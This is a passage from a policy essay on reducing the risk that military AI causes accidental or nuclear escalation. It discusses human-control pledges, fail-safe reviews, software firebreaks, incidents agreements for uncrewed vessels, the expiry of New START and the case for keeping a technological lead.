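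"Involvement" could mean very little. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran. One officer working around the clock to approve them all would have had about 86 seconds per target. Ten officers working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target. Either arrangement would satisfy the pledge as Bessent described it.

Pledges to keep humans in control give officials a reason to ask each other what counts as control, even if leaders already want to do what they promise. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge, because even a hostile human may be less dangerous than a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion.

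### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

A government can also look for its own mistakes without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative promotes fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways someone might use the weapons by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. An American review in the early 1990s led the navy to add coded locks to the launch systems on its missile submarines.

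A review that adequately covered AI would trace which reports to the president contain a model's output and check whether two supposedly independent channels use the same software. Such a review is difficult because the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and nuclear operators often don't understand the models. Updates can also make the findings out of date. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still calling for such reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

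The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop command software from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might remove early-warning radars from any target list that AI draws up. Radars are easy to exclude because their locations are public. Mobile missile launchers would be harder to exclude because the software would need to know which vehicles they were, and their owner is unlikely to tell an opponent.

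### Incidents between autonomous systems

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the number of ships.

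Lamberth and Scharre propose a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vehicles. It could set rules for how an uncrewed vessel behaves near other ships and how an armed one signals that it is about to escalate. Each navy could write its own software, since the rules would cover only how the vessels behave.

A minimum distance between vessels could give supervisors more time to act. Two vessels heading straight for each other at 30 knots close at about 31 metres a second. If they must turn away at two kilometres but fail to, a supervisor has 65 seconds before a collision, compared with more than five minutes if the limit is ten kilometres. A compulsory pause before returning fire would also give supervisors more time. With a ten-minute pause before each reply, the 20 machine-speed exchanges in the earlier example would take more than three hours instead of about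 three minutes.

These rules suit only peacetime and the early part of a crisis. A commander who expects the enemy to ignore the pause will be reluctant to honour it, and neither side would keep ten kilometres away once a war had begun. But the rules would apply when governments most want to avoid an accidental clash.

The agreement remains a proposal. The United States and China already have an understanding on encounters at sea and in the air, and officers from both countries reviewed how it was working at a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments could extend such agreements to uncrewed systems.

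The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in 2023, is broader and weaker. States that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that misbehave. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the final text. Lamberth and Scharre expect American policy statements like this one to influence other countries' views without constraining what those countries build.

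Many states at the United Nations support rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group that published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, wants a binding treaty. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the UN's expert talks on these weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so one military power can block them. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave out the networks that choose the targets, as Schörnig and Alwardt warned.

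### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement.

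When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date or agenda. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks, and that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

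The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. This would remove one source of doubt about the nuclear balance while governments decide how to handle AI. Satellites could monitor much of the freeze. China would probably object that it would be left with a smaller force than the United States and Russia. A freeze would also not limit conventional networks that might find and destroy nuclear forces.

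### The case for staying ahead

Some officials trust superiority more than restraint. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and the same reasoning extends to weapons. An agreement that nobody can verify restrains only the states that keep it, and a clearly stronger state does not have to rely on its rival's promises. If nobody can doubt who would win, the two sides also cannot both expect victory, which is the mutual optimism that Fearon described. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control, cite scholars who argue that arms control can even make war more likely by weakening the balance of power.

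The usual reply is that rivals catch up. The United States greatly enlarged its nuclear stockpile to preserve the large advantage it held in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had lost much of that advantage by the early 1960s. Leads in AI can be shorter. According to Lamberth and Scharre, freely available equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, respectively. A country needs longer than that to build the satellites or submarines that would turn better software into lasting military strength.

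Those examples may understate how long a military lead could last, because rivals cannot download a secret targeting network and the best chips are hard to make. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" on chips. But a lasting lead is also dangerous, because a weaker nuclear power that feared for its retaliatory forces might adopt launch on warning. Better American software would not prevent a false alarm in a Chinese or Russian warning centre.

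Bessent treated the two approaches as compatible and said that competition over AI would not affect the pledge on human involvement. A leading state can adopt some safeguards without losing much of its advantage. For example, it can use separate programs to interpret data from its warning satellites and its radars without slowing improvements to its targeting software.
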